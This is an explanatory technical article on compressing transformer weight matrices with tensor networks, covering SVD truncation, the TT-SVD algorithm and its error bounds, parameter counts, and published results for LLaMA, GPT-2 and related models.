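# Tensor-Network Factorisation of Neural Network Weights: Compression and What It Preserves

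## Weight matrices, tensor networks and what compression changes

Tensor-network factorisation makes a trained neural network smaller. A network stores most of what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. The method replaces some of these matrices with chains or webs of much smaller arrays that multiply together to approximate the matrix they replace. The original model is the network before factorisation, and the factorised model is the network after it.

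Companies already sell compressed models as substitutes for their originals. The Spanish firm Multiverse Computing claims that its tool CompactifAI can shrink a language model by up to 95% with "immaterial" loss of accuracy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Multiverse Computing targets a $570m Series C at a $1.7bn valuation*). One of its newest products is a version of the robot-control model π0.5, reportedly cut from 3.62 billion weights to 1.51 billion (Andrade, 2026, *Multiverse Computing reduce π0.5 a 1.510 millones de parámetros*).

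### Where a transformer keeps its weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. That row becomes a running vector that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual stream, an idea that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Since every later layer reads the same stream, an error in one early matrix carries into the layers after it.

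A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens using four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly a token draws on each earlier token, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix turns the result into an addition to the stream. The feed-forward block treats each token separately. In recent designs, two matrices (the "gate" and "up" projections) each widen the vector. The block then applies a nonlinear function to one of the two results and multiplies it entry by entry with the other, and a third matrix (the "down" projection) narrows the product to the original width. After the last layer, an output embedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

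The sizes are very unequal. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's LLaMA-3-8B as its running example, and the following count is based on that model's dimensions.

| Part | Matrices | Weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output embeddings | two of 128,000 × 4,096 | 1.05 billion | 13% |
| Attention, 32 layers | query and output 4,096 × 4,096; key and value 4,096 × 1,024 | 1.34 billion | 17% |
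| Feed-forward blocks, 32 layers | three of 4,096 × 14,336 | 5.64 billion | 70% |

Compressing only the attention matrices of this model could remove at most a sixth of it. The feed-forward share is usually even higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 256 experts in each layer.

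### Low-rank approximation

The oldest way to shrink a matrix by factorising it rests on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which expresses any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece of a matrix's singular value decomposition takes the input's component along a direction v, scales it by a singular value σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero singular values. Truncation keeps the r pieces with the largest singular values and drops the rest, so an m × n matrix needs about r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix, r = 512 reduces 16.8 million numbers to 4.2 million, while any r above 2,048 requires storing more numbers than the original matrix.

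By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, keeping only the r largest singular values of W gives a rank-r matrix at least as close to W as any other in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, so if the singular values fall slowly, even the best rank-r approximation is poor. The theorem covers only the error in the matrix's entries and doesn't guarantee how that error will affect the network's behaviour.

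### Tensors and tensor networks

In this field, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix two, and a stack of matrices three. Physicists draw a tensor as a shape with one leg for each index. Joining a leg of one tensor to a leg of another means multiplying the tensors and summing over the shared index. For two matrices, this is ordinary matrix multiplication. A tensor network is any set of tensors joined in this way.

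Picture three circles at the corners of a triangle. The sides of the triangle are joined legs, and from each circle one more leg points outward and ends free. Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, use this network as their introductory example. In symbols it is

S_ijk = Σ_abc P_iac Q_ajb R_bck

The outward legs i, j and k are open indices and remain in the result S. The sides a, b and c are bond indices, which disappear in the sum. Suppose each open index takes 100 values and each bond index takes 5. Then S has a million entries, but P, Q and R have only 2,500 each, or 7,500 in all. Most arrays of a million numbers do not have this form exactly, and for them the network gives only an approximation, which improves as the bond indices take more values.

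Removing one side of the triangle leaves the circles in a chain, called a tensor train (TT), the format that matters most for weight compression. Its small tensors are called cores, and the size of the index between two neighbouring cores is called the bond dimension, or TT rank.

A weight matrix has only two indices, so we reshape it into a tensor with more indices to represent it as a long chain. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, for example, we can write each row number from 0 to 4,095 as four digits from 0 to 7, because 4,096 = 8 × 8 × 8 × 8. We can write the column numbers the same way. This turns the matrix into a tensor with eight indices without changing any entries. A chain of four cores can then represent the tensor, with one row digit and one column digit on each core. Physicists call such a chain a matrix product operator (MPO).

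A tensor train differs from the SVD because the matrix is reshaped first. Novikov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Tensorizing Neural Networks* that without reshaping, a tensor train of a matrix is the ordinary low-rank format. With reshaping, rank no longer determines bond dimension, and Hamreras and colleagues note that a full-rank matrix can have small bonds while a low-rank matrix can have large ones. For example, the 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, has full rank, so removing even one component of its SVD damages it. But it is also the combination of four 8 × 8 identity matrices, one for each digit, so a tensor train stores it exactly in 256 numbers with a bond dimension of 1. By contrast, a matrix built from two random vectors as uvᵀ has rank one and fits in 8,192 numbers, but an exact tensor train over the same digits would generally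 need a middle bond of 4,096. Finding out which format suits a trained weight matrix therefore requires measurement.

### Where the method came from

Quantum physicists needed tensor networks because their arrays were too large to store. Describing a system of N spins, each with two states, takes 2ᴺ numbers. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Mathematical Tools Trailblazing the Quantum Future* (2026), the description of 100 atoms would not fit on all the hard drives on Earth. Roger Penrose devised tensor-network diagrams in the 1970s. In 1992, Steven White introduced the density matrix renormalization group, an algorithm for chains of quantum particles that turned out to work on a tensor train.

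*A Practical Introduction to Tensor Networks* (Orús, 2013) explains why these methods succeed in physics. Particles mostly interact with near neighbours, and in a large class of such systems the low-energy states have limited entanglement, the quantum form of correlation. In these states, the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows with the region's boundary, not its volume, and small bonds can carry that much correlation. The argument for neural networks is looser. Hamreras and colleagues, all three of whom list Multiverse Computing as an affiliation, reason that real-world data is highly structured and that weights trained on it should inherit some of that structure. This is plausible but unproven.

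Numerical analysts reached the same chain independently. In *Tensor-Train Decomposition*, Oseledets (2011) sought a stable way to handle arrays with 10, 100 or even 1,000 indices, such as those in molecular dynamics and financial modelling. The name comes from the diagram, which looks like linked train carriages, and Oseledets acknowledges that other fields already knew the format as a matrix product state. Another predecessor, the Tucker decomposition, came from psychometrics and uses one small central tensor and one matrix for each index.

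Novikov and colleagues then applied the tensor train to neural networks, storing the weights of fully connected layers in image classifiers in this format and training the cores directly. In the VGG networks, a standard family of classifiers at the time, they reported shrinking a single layer's matrix by a factor of up to 200,000. The whole network shrank by a factor of only up to 7, because the other layers kept their size.

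Vendors and researchers often describe tensor-network compression as "quantum-inspired", but it doesn't use a quantum computer. The review *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026) defines quantum-inspired algorithms as methods "executable entirely on conventional hardware", and factorising a weight matrix is ordinary linear algebra on an ordinary processor. Quasar 1.1, a compressed GLM-5.2 released in September 2026, was also compressed without a quantum computer, but the company generated part of its retraining data with circuits on an IBM quantum processor, according to Multiverse Computing's *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data*.

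### Other ways to shrink a model

Tensor-network factorisation is an alternative to three more common compression techniques, and is often combined with them. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits but keeps the number of weights the same. Pruning removes individual weights or whole components, such as experts or layers. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one.

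Product labels do not always distinguish pruning from factorisation. Quasar 1.1 is smaller because each layer was pruned from 256 experts to 148. Multiverse Computing credits tensor-network methods with choosing which experts to keep, but results from this model are evidence about pruning more than about factorised matrices. The company also acknowledges that compression alone gives a smaller model that is "worse at its job". Further training has to recover the lost quality, a step the industry calls healing.

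Researchers commonly track the damage from compression with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

### Four things a compressed model might preserve

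A claim that a factorised model "preserves" the original's performance can mean that it has the same benchmark score, the same preferred answer to each question, the same probabilities behind those answers, or the same internal computation producing them. Each of these implies the ones before it, but not the ones after it.

In a hypothetical example, three factorised models, A, B and C, answer four yes-or-no questions. The table gives the probability each model assigns to the correct answer. A model gets a question right if that probability is above 0.5.

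| Question | Original | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Score | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Model A has the same score as the original but gets different questions right. It fails question 1, which the original got right, and passes question 4, which the original got wrong. Each such change is called a flip, and these two cancel out in the total. The equal score doesn't help a user who relied on the original for questions like question 1.

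Model B has no flips, but its probabilities have changed a lot. This matters when the output is sampled from those probabilities, as it is in most chat systems. On question 1, the original would give the wrong answer one time in twenty, and B nearly one time in two. The change also matters when low-confidence answers are sent to a human for checking. With a threshold of 0.8, B's answer to question 1 would be sent for checking, while the original's would not.

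Model C matches every probability exactly. But suppose all four questions ask whether the sum of two numbers is even. The original adds the numbers and checks the last digit of the total. C checks whether the numbers are both odd or both even, which always gives the same answer without adding them. Both models misread the same numeral in question 4. A monitoring tool that reads the total from the original's residual stream would find no total in C, and a new question asking for the sum itself would distinguish the two models.

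## How to factorise one weight matrix as a tensor train

TT-SVD is the standard algorithm for turning a trained weight matrix into a tensor train. Oseledets published it together with the format. The algorithm applies the singular value decomposition repeatedly, each time splitting off one core and dropping the smallest singular values.

### The algorithm step by step

Suppose we want to factorise W, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix the size of a query matrix in LLaMA-3-8B, into a chain of three cores with bond dimension 100.

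1. **Split the indices.** Since 4,096 = 16 × 16 × 16, write each row number as three digits i₁, i₂, i₃ from 0 to 15, with i₁ the most significant. Write each column number as j₁, j₂, j₃ in the same way.
2. **Pair them.** Put i₁ with j₁, i₂ with j₂ and i₃ with j₃. Each pair takes 16 × 16 = 256 values, so W is now a tensor with three indices of 256 values each.
3. **Unfold.** Lay the tensor out as a matrix again, with the pair (i₁, j₁) numbering the rows and the other two pairs together numbering the columns. This matrix is 256 × 65,536.
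4. **Apply an SVD and truncate.** The unfolded matrix has at most 256 nonzero singular values. Keep the 100 largest. The 100 matching left singular vectors, with 256 numbers each, form the first core.
5. **Pass on the remainder.** Multiply the 100 singular values into their right singular vectors, which gives a 100 × 65,536 matrix. Move the pair (i₂, j₂) from the columns to the rows, so that the remainder becomes 25,600 × 256.
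6. **Repeat.** Apply another SVD and keep 100 singular values. The left singular vectors form the second core, a 100 × 16 × 16 × 100 array. What remains is a 100 × 256 matrix, which is the third core.

W is a 16 × 16 grid of blocks, each 256 × 256, and the digits i₁ and j₁ pick out one block. Each row of the unfolded matrix in step 3 is one of these blocks written out in a line. The first SVD finds 100 block patterns whose weighted sums best approximate all 256 blocks, and the first core holds the weights. The second SVD treats each of the 100 block patterns as a 16 × 16 grid of tiles, 25,600 in all, and finds 100 tile patterns whose weighted sums approximate these tiles. The third core holds the tile patterns, and the second core holds the weights that combine them into block patterns.

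For a chain of d cores, the finished approximation is

W(i, j) ≈ G₁[i₁, j₁] · G₂[i₂, j₂] · … · G_d[i_d, j_d]

Here G_k[i_k, j_k] is the matrix in core k for digits i_k and j_k. It has r_{k−1} rows and r_k columns, where r₁ to r_{d−1} are the bond dimensions and r₀ = r_d = 1. In the example, each entry of W is the product of a row of 100 numbers, a 100 × 100 matrix and a column of 100 numbers.

Step 2 pairs the row and column digits so that no cut in the chain separates all the rows from all the columns. If all the row digits came first and all the column digits after them, the unfolded matrix at the middle cut would be W itself, and an exact chain would need a bond there as large as the ordinary rank of W. Tarasov and colleagues call the paired format a "tensor train matrix" and reserve "tensor train" for a chain with one open index per core.

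### How large the error can be

Truncation errors in TT-SVD are easy to track. Let ε_k² be the sum of the squared singular values that the algorithm drops at cut k, and let Ŵ be the matrix that the finished chain multiplies out to. Then

‖W − Ŵ‖_F² = ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_{d−1}²

The online tutorial *TT-SVD Algorithm* explains that the errors add exactly in this way because each dropped part is orthogonal to everything the algorithm keeps. We therefore know the Frobenius-norm error as soon as the sweep ends, without multiplying the cores back together.

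Oseledets also gave a bound that needs no sweep. For each cut, unfold the original W with the first k pairs as rows and the remaining pairs as columns. Let η_k² be the sum of its squared singular values beyond the r_k largest. Earlier truncations can only reduce what is left to drop later, so ε_k ≤ η_k, and

‖W − Ŵ‖_F ≤ √(η₁² + η₂² + … + η_{d−1}²)

The same quantities limit how much better any other chain could do. A chain with bond dimension r_k at cut k multiplies out to a matrix whose unfolding there has rank r_k at most. By the Eckart–Young theorem, its error is at least η_k. This holds at every cut, so the best possible chain has an error of at least the largest η_k. Each of the d − 1 terms under the root is then no larger than the best squared error, which gives the quasi-optimality guarantee:

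‖W − Ŵ‖_F ≤ √(d−1) · ‖W − W_best‖_F

With two cores the factor is 1, so TT-SVD finds the best chain. With three cores its error is at most 41% above the best possible. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2026) used 12 cores because 4,096 = 2¹², so the factor is √11, or about 3.3. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for ordinary low-rank approximation because it covers only the Frobenius norm. Truncating the SVD of a matrix is also optimal in the operator norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch a unit vector.

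Nobody has found an efficient algorithm with a better general guarantee. *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (Amsel, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether a polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the factor by any amount, or whether complexity theory rules this out. Its August 2026 update records no solution. For a particular weight matrix, though, the worst case need not matter. The best achievable error lies between the largest η_k and the chain's actual error, so if these two are close, a better algorithm would gain little.

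A user can set the maximum error and let the algorithm find the bond dimensions. With d cores, the relative error stays within τ if the singular values dropped at each cut have a combined norm of at most τ‖W‖_F/√(d−1). For a 10% error and three cores, that is about 7% of the norm of W at each of the two cuts. The tutorial suggests keeping a running total of the error so that later cuts can use any allowed error left over from earlier ones. Even so, the bond dimensions may be larger than necessary. *Tensor Networks for Latent Variable Analysis. Part I* (2016) reports that TT-SVD tends to select higher ranks than it needs when it must separate a signal from noise, and that it works less well when the target ranks are low, as they must be for strong compression. One remedy is to start from the TT-SVD result and re-solve for one core at a time while holding the others fixed. Each step is a least-squares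 problem, so the error can't increase.

TT-rounding, also from Oseledets, shrinks the bonds of an existing chain by running the same sweep on its cores, without rebuilding the full matrix. This makes it possible to produce several sizes of the same model from one factorisation of W.

### Counting the numbers in a chain

Core k has r_{k−1} × m_k × n_k × r_k entries, where m_k and n_k are the numbers of values that its row digit and column digit can take. The original matrix in the example has 16,777,216 entries. The chain has

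25,600 + 2,560,000 + 25,600 = 2,611,200

which is 6.4 times fewer. Nearly all of them are in the middle core, whose size grows with the square of the bond dimension. Doubling the bond to 200 would raise the total to 10.3 million, and the saving vanishes at a bond dimension of about 255. At 256 the chain can represent any 4,096 × 4,096 matrix exactly, but it has 16,908,288 numbers, slightly more than the matrix it replaces.

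An ordinary low-rank factorisation costs 8,192 numbers for each unit of rank, so the same budget of 2,611,200 numbers pays for rank 318. This doesn't make it more accurate than a chain with bond dimension 100, because the two figures count different things. Even between tensor trains, bond dimensions are comparable only if the matrix is split in the same way:

| Split of 4,096 | Cores | Numbers at bond dimension 100 | Bond dimension that 2,611,200 numbers allow | Factor √(d−1) |
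|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 819,200 | 318 | 1 |
| 16 × 16 × 16 | 3 | 2,611,200 | 100 | 1.41 |
| 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 | 4 | 827,392 | 317 | 1.73 |
| twelve 2s | 12 | 219,936 | 442 | 3.32 |

The counts for 4 and 12 cores are based on smaller bonds near the ends of the chain, where bonds never need to reach 100. With 12 cores, for example, the first pair of digits takes only four values, so the first bond never needs to exceed 4. In general, the largest bond an exact chain can need at a cut is the number of combinations of values that the pairs to its left or to its right can take, whichever is smaller.

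The rows and columns don't have to split into digits of equal size. Tarasov and colleagues work through an example with a 14,336 × 4,096 down projection in LLaMA-3-8B. They split 14,336 as 8 × 14 × 16 × 8 and 4,096 as 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, so the chain has 128r + 240r² numbers at bond dimension r. At r = 64 that is about a million, around 60 times fewer than the 58.7 million in the matrix.

The formula also gives the compression factor of almost 200,000 that Novikov and colleagues reported for one layer of an image classifier. The layer's matrix was 25,088 × 4,096, with over 100 million entries. They replaced it with six cores with a bond dimension of 2, which contain 528 numbers in total. The share of test images whose correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses rose only from 11.2% to 11.5%. Because they trained the cores directly and retrained the layers after them, the result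 shows only that a layer with 528 weights was enough in that network. The original matrix may not have been close to any chain with a bond dimension of 2, so the result gives little evidence of how well TT-SVD would work on a trained matrix.

Published counts are worth recomputing. Javanmard, Pandit and Mardani (2026), in *Compressing Transformer Language Models via Matrix Product Operator Decomposition*, give the same formula and apply it to a language model with about a million parameters. Their two feed-forward matrices have the same digits with rows and columns exchanged, so both should need 2,816 numbers at bond dimension 8, but their table lists 4,864 for one of them. Correcting this would raise the compression of each transformer block at that bond dimension from the listed 11.0 times to 12.4 times.

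### Bond dimension is different from matrix rank

A 4 × 4 example with two cores shows why the identity matrix suits a tensor train and a product such as uvᵀ generally does not. Each row number and column number splits into two binary digits, so the matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks. Unfolding writes each block out as one row. For the identity matrix this gives:

```
1 0 0 0              1 0 0 1
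0 1 0 0   unfolds    0 0 0 0
0 0 1 0   to         0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1              1 0 0 1
```

The identity has rank 4, but every row of the unfolded matrix on the right is either zero or (1, 0, 0, 1), so that matrix has rank 1. The chain therefore needs only one bond value to store the identity exactly.

Now take the matrix on the right as the one to compress. It is the product vvᵀ of the vector v = (1, 0, 0, 1) with itself, so its rank is 1. Its four blocks each contain a single 1, in a different position each time:

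```
1 0 0 1              1 0 0 0
0 0 0 0   unfolds    0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0   to         0 0 1 0
1 0 0 1              0 0 0 1
```

The unfolded matrix is the identity, with rank 4, so an exact chain needs a bond dimension of 4. That chain would use 32 numbers to store a matrix of 16 entries, while an ordinary rank-one factorisation needs only 8. Unfolding turns each of these two matrices into the other, so the easiest case for each format is the hardest for the other.

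The difference persists under truncation. The matrix I + 0.1vvᵀ is the identity plus a small amount of the other pattern. Its unfolded form has singular values 2.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Keeping only the largest gives a chain of 8 numbers that multiplies out to 1.05 times the identity, with a relative error of 8%. The matrix's own singular values are 1.2, 1, 1 and 1, so a rank-one approximation, also with 8 numbers, has a relative error of 82%. For vvᵀ + 0.1I, the two errors are swapped.

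A chain with bond dimension 1 multiplies out to a Kronecker product. The Kronecker product A ⊗ B replaces each entry a of A with the block aB, so the 4 × 4 identity is the Kronecker product of two 2 × 2 identities. The rank of A ⊗ B is the product of the ranks of A and B, but storing it takes only as many numbers as A and B contain together. Tarasov and colleagues illustrate this with a 4,096 × 128 matrix, the query projection of a single attention head. A Kronecker product of a 64 × 16 and a 64 × 8 matrix uses 1,536 numbers and can reach the full rank of 128, whereas a low-rank factorisation would need about 540,000 numbers to reach that rank. They add that the comparison concerns attainable rank only. Kronecker products of this form are a small, structured subset of the matrices with rank 128.

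Larger bond dimensions give sums of Kronecker products. The three-core chain with bond dimension 100 is a sum of 10,000 Kronecker products, one for each pair of values of the two bond indices. These products share factors, so the sum uses only 10,200 different 16 × 16 matrices.

### Which structure is cheap to store

The table below gives the rank and the largest bond dimension for several kinds of 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, again with 4,096 split as 16 × 16 × 16 and no truncation.

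| Matrix | Rank | Bond dimension | Numbers in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4,096 | 1 | 768 |
| Shift of every entry of a vector by one place, with the last moving to the front | 4,096 | 2 | 2,048 |
| Diagonal matrix with arbitrary nonzero entries | 4,096 | at most 16 | at most 73,728 |
| Reordering that reverses the three digits of each position | 4,096 | 256 | 16,908,288 |
| uvᵀ for two random vectors u and v | 1 | 256 | 16,908,288 |
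| Independent random entries | 4,096 | 256 | 16,908,288 |

A tensor train needs few parameters when the blocks of a matrix resemble each other and the tiles inside those blocks do too. The shift matrix has only two kinds of nonzero block. Blocks on the diagonal contain a shorter shift, and the blocks next to them contain a single 1 in a corner, for the entry that crosses from one block to the next. The bond works like the carry in addition. A diagonal matrix has only 16 nonzero blocks, so 16 patterns are always enough.

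Reversing the digits, like the shift, only reorders a vector's entries, but it sends information from the first digit to the last and makes all 256 blocks different. The same happens with uvᵀ, where each block is the product of one stretch of u and one stretch of v, and for random vectors no block is a combination of the others. An ordinary low-rank factorisation of uvᵀ is compact because it uses a different regularity, namely that all rows of the matrix are multiples of a single row.

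The bond dimension therefore also depends on the order of the rows and columns, which is partly arbitrary in a trained network. Shuffling the rows of the identity matrix leaves its rank at 4,096 but can raise its bond dimension from 1 to 256. Hamreras and colleagues describe bond dimensions as a measure of "spatial" correlations between weights, where "spatial" refers to positions in the grid that the reshaping creates.

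A matrix of independent random entries has neither kind of structure, so it is a useful baseline. By standard results on random matrices, a three-core chain with 2,611,200 numbers would approximate such a matrix with a relative error of about 91%, and a low-rank factorisation of the same size with about 86%. A factorisation of a trained matrix is meaningful only if its error is much lower. The baseline can also help identify doubtful figures. Javanmard and colleagues report reconstruction errors of at most 42% at bond dimension 4, measured on a model with random initial weights. Most of their attention matrices unfold to 64 × 256. In a random matrix of that shape, the four largest singular values account for at most about 14% of the sum of the squared singular values, so the error should be around 93%. Either the weights they measured were not random, or the reported quantity is not the relative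 Frobenius error they define.

We can check whether trained weights have block structure from their singular values, without running the model. The test is simplest with two cores and a 64 × 64 split, because the unfolded matrix is also 4,096 × 4,096 and each unit of bond dimension adds as many parameters as a unit of rank. The tensor train has the smaller Frobenius error if the unfolded matrix's singular values fall faster than the original's; otherwise, the low-rank factorisation does.

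Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, compared spectra in this way for weights of the open language models Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. Regrouping the weights for two cores made the spectrum flatter than that of the original matrices, so a tensor train would lose more than an ordinary SVD. Lu also tried tensor trains on GPT-2's embedding matrix, with a separate chain for each token's row. At the required accuracy, the chains took up 1.55 times as much space as the original embeddings. The largest available bond dimension was needed for 94% of the rows in GPT-2 and all 50,272 rows in the larger OPT-1.3B.

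These results are evidence that ordinary trained weights, in their existing order, lack the structure that a tensor train exploits. Lu found no gain in any of the three reshapings tested, but does not claim that the pattern is universal. The measurements also concern only the entries of the matrices, and retraining the cores afterwards could change the outcome.

### Where a change in behaviour can come from

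If TT-SVD drops only singular values that are zero, the chain multiplies out to W exactly, so the model gives the same output for every input, apart from tiny rounding differences. Splitting a matrix into cores does not by itself make the model simpler, more general or less accurate. Any change in its function comes from dropping nonzero singular values or from later training.

A simple way to test an implementation is therefore to factorise one layer without truncation and compare the model's outputs with the original model's. A noticeable difference points to a programming error, most likely in the order of the digits, since a mistake there rearranges the matrix's entries without changing its size or Frobenius norm.

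Truncation replaces W with W + E, where E is a fixed matrix of errors, so an input x now produces Wx + Ex instead of Wx. The software can apply the cores one after another or first multiply them into a dense matrix. Both methods compute the same map but use different amounts of memory and arithmetic. An evaluator can therefore put the dense matrices back into the original architecture and study the compressed model's behaviour without tensor-network software.

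Retraining then changes the cores, and so the map they represent. The result is no longer the approximation to W that TT-SVD found, so the TT-SVD error bound no longer applies. To separate the effects of truncation and retraining, an evaluator needs the original model, the truncated model before retraining, and the retrained model. If a vendor releases only the retrained model, a difference from the original could come from either step.

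## Choosing layers, formats and ranks, and retraining the result

LLaMA-3-8B has 226 large weight matrices, seven in each of its 32 layers and two for the embeddings. Compressing the whole model requires choosing which matrices to factorise, in what format and at what rank, and how to retrain the result. The choice of matrices nearly determines the format, because some groups of matrices form a tensor with meaningful indices, while others have to be reshaped arbitrarily.

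### Formats other than the tensor train

A Tucker decomposition shortens each index of a tensor separately. For a tensor with three indices it is

X(i, j, k) ≈ Σ_abc G(a, b, c) · A(i, a) · B(j, b) · C(k, c)

Suppose i takes 4,096 values and a takes 64. The matrix A then holds 64 patterns over the 4,096 positions, and the central tensor G records how the patterns for the different indices combine. Each index has its own rank, and a user can leave an index at full length. The drawback is that G has one entry for every combination of a, b and c, so each extra index multiplies its size. Tucker therefore suits tensors with three or four indices. A tensor train works better for long chains of digits because its size grows only in proportion to the number of cores.

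The canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition is the special case in which G is zero except on its diagonal. It writes the tensor as a sum of R terms, each a product of one vector per index, and needs only R numbers for each value of each index. Tarasov and colleagues point out that CP is the only common format whose factors are unique under mild conditions, which makes it attractive when the factors are meant to be interpreted. It is also the hardest to compute. Finding the smallest R that reproduces the tensor exactly is NP-hard, and a best approximation for a given R may not exist.

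A Kronecker product is a tensor train with bond dimension 1, and two projects used one per matrix to compress GPT-2. KnGPT retrained the compressed model by distillation and, according to Tarasov and colleagues, got better perplexity than DistilGPT2 at the same compression. TQCompressor later reordered rows and columns before factorising and improved the compression further.

Tarasov and colleagues also compared formats directly by training models with the architecture of GPT-2 small from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens. They varied the format of the linear layers and trained each setting three times. The factorised models below have 33 to 35 million weights outside the embeddings, and the perplexities are the exponentials of the reported losses.

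| Linear layers | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Dense (85 million weights) | 28 |
| Sum of Kronecker products, i.e. a two-core tensor train | 35 |
| Ordinary low-rank factorisation | 37 |
| Three-core tensor train | 43 |
| Chain with row digits and column digits on separate cores | 48 |

Two cores did better than three at the same size, so a longer chain isn't always better. The splits were fixed and every layer had the same rank, and tuning either could change the order. The second and third rows also reverse the order that Lu found for finished models. Both results can hold, because training in a given format can adapt the weights to that format, while nothing in training with dense matrices pushes them towards it.

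The same caution applies to PicoGPT, the million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare's text. Javanmard and colleagues replaced each of its linear layers with a tensor train, using two cores for each attention matrix and three for each feed-forward matrix.

| Bond dimension | Parameters | Next characters predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 1,020,224 | 52.8% |
| 32 | 408,832 | 52.4% |
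| 16 | 191,872 | 51.6% |
| 8 | 110,592 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 78,336 | 36.8% |

At bond dimension 16, the model has less than a fifth of the parameters and loses 1.2 percentage points. But these models also started from random cores, with one run each. The table therefore shows how much a small tensor-train model can learn about Shakespeare from scratch, rather than how much of a trained model survives compression. Javanmard and colleagues wrote code for the other workflow, in which TT-SVD compresses a trained model and 500 steps of training follow, but left a fuller study of it to later work.

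### Attention heads as one tensor

Attention has the most natural tensor structure of any part of a transformer. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and each head has its own slice of the query, key, value and output matrices. In LLaMA 2 7B, every slice connects the 4,096 entries of the residual stream to 128 entries inside the head. After transposing the output slices, we can stack all the slices in one layer into a tensor with four indices: residual-stream position (4,096), position within the head (128), type of matrix (4) and head (32).

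*TensorLLM* (2025) applies a Tucker decomposition to this stack and leaves the head index at full length. All heads then share the same factor matrices, and each keeps its own slice of the central tensor. The reported compression of the attention weights is up to about 250 times, with no data or training, and with better scores than the original on several reasoning benchmarks. Zagitov and colleagues rebuilt the method with ranks of 64, 4 and 2 for the first three indices, and the count for one LLaMA 2 7B layer is easy to check:

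| Part | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream factor, shared by all heads | 4,096 × 64 | 262,144 |
| Within-head factor, shared | 128 × 4 | 512 |
| Matrix-type factor, shared | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| Central tensor | 64 × 4 × 2 × 32 | 16,384 |
| Total | | 279,048 |

The original stack has 67.1 million entries, 240 times as many as the factorised version. These ranks are very restrictive. All 32 heads must read from and write to the residual stream through the same 64 directions. The maximum rank of a query slice falls from 128 to 4. Because the matrix type has rank 2, a head's query, key, value and output slices are all weighted sums of the same two small matrices.

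Even so, when Zagitov and colleagues compressed the attention weights of one middle layer this way, perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose only from 5.12 to 5.28. The model probably depends little on that layer's attention, since so few numbers are unlikely to still describe what 32 heads were doing. Removing the layer's attention entirely would be a useful comparison. The saving is also small, because a 240-fold reduction in one layer's attention removes only about 1% of the model's parameters outside the embeddings. Compressing five consecutive layers of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, in the same way lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 50.5% to 45.8%, so the benchmark gains did not carry over to a longer run of layers.

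LeSTD, a later method, starts from the same stack but reduces the storage needed for the central tensor, which becomes large at the higher ranks an accurate Tucker decomposition needs. It sets the less important entries of that tensor to zero and stores only the rest. Tarasov and colleagues calculate what this would mean for LLaMA-3-8B. That model has 32 query heads but only 8 key and value heads, so the four types of matrix don't fit in one tensor. One stack holds the query and output slices, and another holds the key and value slices. With residual-stream ranks of 1,024 and 256, and 70% of the central tensors' entries set to zero, a layer's attention weights would shrink from 41.9 million numbers to 6.6 million, a compression ratio of 6.4. Recording which entries were kept takes extra space, and using one bit per entry would lower the ratio to about 6.1 at 16 bits per weight.

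The shared residual-stream factors contain 5.2 million of those 6.6 million numbers. Sharing these factors saves more parameters when many heads use them, so newer models with few key and value heads benefit less.

### Feed-forward blocks and embeddings

The feed-forward matrices have no comparable structure. If we stack the gate, up and down projections into a tensor with three slices, there is no particular reason for the slices to share patterns, because the model never sums over the index that labels them. So people usually reshape each matrix and use a tensor train. Zagitov and colleagues did this with 12 cores and a maximum bond dimension of 64, which made the feed-forward block of a LLaMA 2 7B layer almost 400 times smaller.

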